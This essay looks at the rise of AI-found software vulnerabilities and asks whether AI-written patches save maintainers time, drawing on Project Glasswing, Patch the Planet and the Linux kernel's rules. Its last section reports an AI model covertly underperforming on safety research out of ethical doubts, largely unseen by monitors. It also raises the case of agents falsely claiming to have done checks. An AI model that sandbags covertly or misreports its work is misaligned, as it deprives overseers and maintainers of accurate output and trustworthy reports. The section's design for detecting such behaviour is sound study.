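Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. It did not publish how many of the fixes caused regressions, how many its developers later undid, or how often the second agent rejected the first one's work. About 75 of the 1,072 fixes would be incomplete at Li and Paxson's rate of 7%, and about 134 at the 12.5% that Trail of Bits found among its clients. Chrome's developers may do better than either rate, since they have excellent tests and know the code, but we can't tell from the number of fixes alone.

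Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI models to find vulnerabilities in widely used software. In a May 2026 update quoted by 1Password, Anthropic wrote that progress had once depended on how fast people could find flaws: "Now it's limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch." Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion after its first week and called finding bugs "the easy part".

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) welcomed the number of flaws found but noticed that almost none had patches. Schneier also thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without providing details.

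A low share of patched flaws isn't suspicious in itself. Patch the Planet has engineers specifically to write fixes, yet maintainers had merged patches for only 23% of the 2,055 issues in the later tally, and 67% had no patch at all. A programme that only sends reports would probably have a lower share, especially in its first months. But Schneier is right about the missing details. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether maintainers are overworked, whether the fixes are difficult, or whether many of the findings aren't worth fixing.

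A commenter under Schneier's post says flyingpenguin's author asked why Anthropic doesn't attach a patch to each report. The comment isn't reliable evidence of what Anthropic offers, but the question is reasonable, and the answer depends on whether a patch saves the maintainer any work.

### Who does the reviewing

When a report comes without a patch, the maintainer has to understand the flaw, reproduce it, judge its severity, write the fix, write the tests and make sure the flaw doesn't come back (PentesterLab, 2026). A good patch with tests saves the maintainer several of these steps, but a bad one adds work, because the maintainer has to discover that it's bad and then write the fix anyway.

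Suppose a maintainer takes six hours to write a fix and two to review someone else's. If half of the patches that arrive are good, the maintainer spends an average of five hours on each flaw (2 + 0.5 × 6), one hour less than without the patches. If only a quarter are good, the average is six and a half hours (2 + 0.75 × 6), half an hour more than without them. The patches save time only if the share of good ones exceeds the review time divided by the writing time, which here is one in three. For a complex flaw, a review might take five hours, which would raise that threshold to five in six. These figures assume that the maintainer always spots a bad patch. An incomplete fix that gets through does more harm than one the maintainer rejects, and some of that harm falls on users.

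Few projects have developers with much time to spare. Research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited by OpenAI, found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Patch the Planet shifts some of the work from maintainers to OpenAI and Trail of Bits. A selected project gets an engineer for a week and six months of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's paid service. What happens afterwards is less certain, because the maintainers have to look after the new tests and fuzzing tools and still have the backlog. In the later tally, 1,376 confirmed issues had no patch, or about 19 per codebase. At six hours each, 19 issues would take one maintainer nearly three working weeks. The 207 open patches, about three per codebase, are a much smaller burden.

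Projects differed widely, which the averages don't show. One maintainer wrote that the project now had "hundreds of actionable bug reports", many with proposed fixes. Another praised the findings but said it would take a while to get through them all.

Some maintainers prefer not to receive patches. In the first-week list, the Go programming language appears to be the project whose maintainers asked for reports only. Trail of Bits filed 18 reports and sent no code. The list includes no reason for the request and no mention of AI, so the request may not be specific to AI-written code. It makes sense if the Go developers can write a fix faster than they can check a stranger's, but they then have to write all 18 fixes themselves.

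The aiohttp maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours, seven of them in a single five-hour period. Trail of Bits admired their speed, and nothing suggests that the fixes were faulty. But working so quickly left little time to search for variants, and several of the flaws involved rules that a program can easily break in more than one place, such as which website may receive a user's login details.

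The Linux kernel accepts AI-written patches, but its documentation on AI coding assistants makes the person who sends a patch responsible for reviewing the code and for the whole contribution. That person must also sign off the patch, which an AI agent isn't allowed to do, and should name the AI tool in the commit message. These rules give maintainers someone to question and discourage people from forwarding code they haven't read. A patch that a person has signed off can still be wrong, as about 15% of the Minnesota patches were.

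Wheeler's OpenSSF guide warns developers to expect AI-written fixes that handle only a special case, add a new vulnerability or interfere with correct operation. It compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write plenty of straightforward code but struggle when a fix depends on how a particular project works. AI systems do best when the fix is confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines and someone has told them what to fix.

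It is risky for maintainers to review small patches less carefully than large ones, since a patch can be small because the agent missed the root cause. In the mruby case from SEC-bench, the agent added one check where the program crashed, but the mistake was in the compiler.

A safer way to save time is to ask the sender for evidence. A project could require a test that fails before the patch and passes after it, an explanation of the root cause, a list of the similar code the sender examined, and a few legitimate inputs near the limit with their expected results. This evidence doesn't prove that a patch is complete, but it gives the reviewer specific things to check, and the sender does the work of producing it.

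### Intentions that aren't in the code

The sender of a patch can't do all of the reviewer's work, because only the project's maintainers know what the program is supposed to do. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues more generally in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (2026) that neither a program nor a formal specification ever captures exactly what people want from the program.

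In Saxe's example, only doctors who are US citizens may look up patients in a medical database, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners who are US citizens. The rule isn't written anywhere in the code, so an AI agent reading the program can't tell whether this is a flaw. It may look like a deliberate feature, and in another hospital it would be. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, because the missing fact is a decision that people made elsewhere or, sometimes, haven't made yet.

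Saxe also points out that modern programs usually depend on other organisations' systems, whose code the developer can't see. A patch may be correct only if another company's server behaves a certain way, which testing the patched program alone wouldn't confirm.

Many flaws don't involve this sort of rule. Software that writes past the end of a buffer, for example, is flawed at any hospital. Saxe accepts this, and expects AI to find and fix memory errors with little human involvement. The argument is therefore much weaker for projects whose serious flaws are mostly of this kind, such as a web server or an image library written in C.

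But the reply is stronger for finding a memory error than for fixing one. A programmer can stop the overflow in the first section's buffer example knowing only the size of the buffer, but must also decide whether the program should reject a long name, shorten it or use a larger buffer. Similarly, PHP's range() function clearly shouldn't crash, but the AI system's patch still gave the wrong result.

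In most such cases the intention is recorded somewhere, even if it isn't in the faulty function. Developers and agents can both look for it in the manual, the existing tests, a published standard or other parts of the code, so Saxe's argument applies only where these records are missing or contradict each other. One of the 18 Go reports, for instance, concerns a limit that the documentation describes but the code doesn't enforce. The developers could enforce the limit or correct the documentation, and the code alone doesn't show which they intended.

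Comments from maintainers in Patch the Planet partly support Saxe. One said other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". Another said the programme had brought up design decisions from 10, 20 or 30 years ago that were built into the code and ought to be documented.

Documenting such decisions seems to help. The security documentation for pyca/cryptography greatly reduced false positives in Trail of Bits' results. Trail of Bits also got its most consistent results from projects with a file listing which documents AI agents should read. It measured reports, not patches, but the same information should help an agent avoid treating an intentional feature as a flaw and breaking it.

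### If a model does poor work without saying so

The faults described so far could all be honest mistakes, but a model might also do worse work than it can without saying so. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this on some safety research. The model did less of the work on coding tasks presented as safety research than on similar tasks presented as research into making models more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

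Researchers could test whether a model covertly does poor work for some clients by giving it the same vulnerabilities under different descriptions. One description might say the code belongs to a hospital, and another that it belongs to an organisation whose work the model might object to. The code, tools and time limits would have to be identical. The researchers would then grade the patches on hidden variants and legitimate inputs, and compare the failures with what the model had said about its work. One bad patch would be weak evidence, since models often write incomplete fixes for any client. Consistently worse patches under one description would be evidence of covert poor work if the model didn't disclose the difference.

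The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose a model normally fixes 60% of the flaws completely, but only 50% when it objects to the organisation. With 100 patches under each description, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need roughly 400 under each to be likely to detect it. At the $2 to $3 per attempt that 1Password paid, generating all 800 patches would cost about $2,000, and checking them properly would cost far more.

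A maintainer can't run such an experiment on a single pull request, but can reject an incomplete patch without knowing why it is incomplete. If a hidden variant still works, the patch is incomplete, whether the agent was careless or weakened it deliberately. If the agent writes in its explanation that it searched for similar code and found nothing, the maintainer should ask for the search results or repeat the search, because an agent that had skipped the search could write the same sentence.
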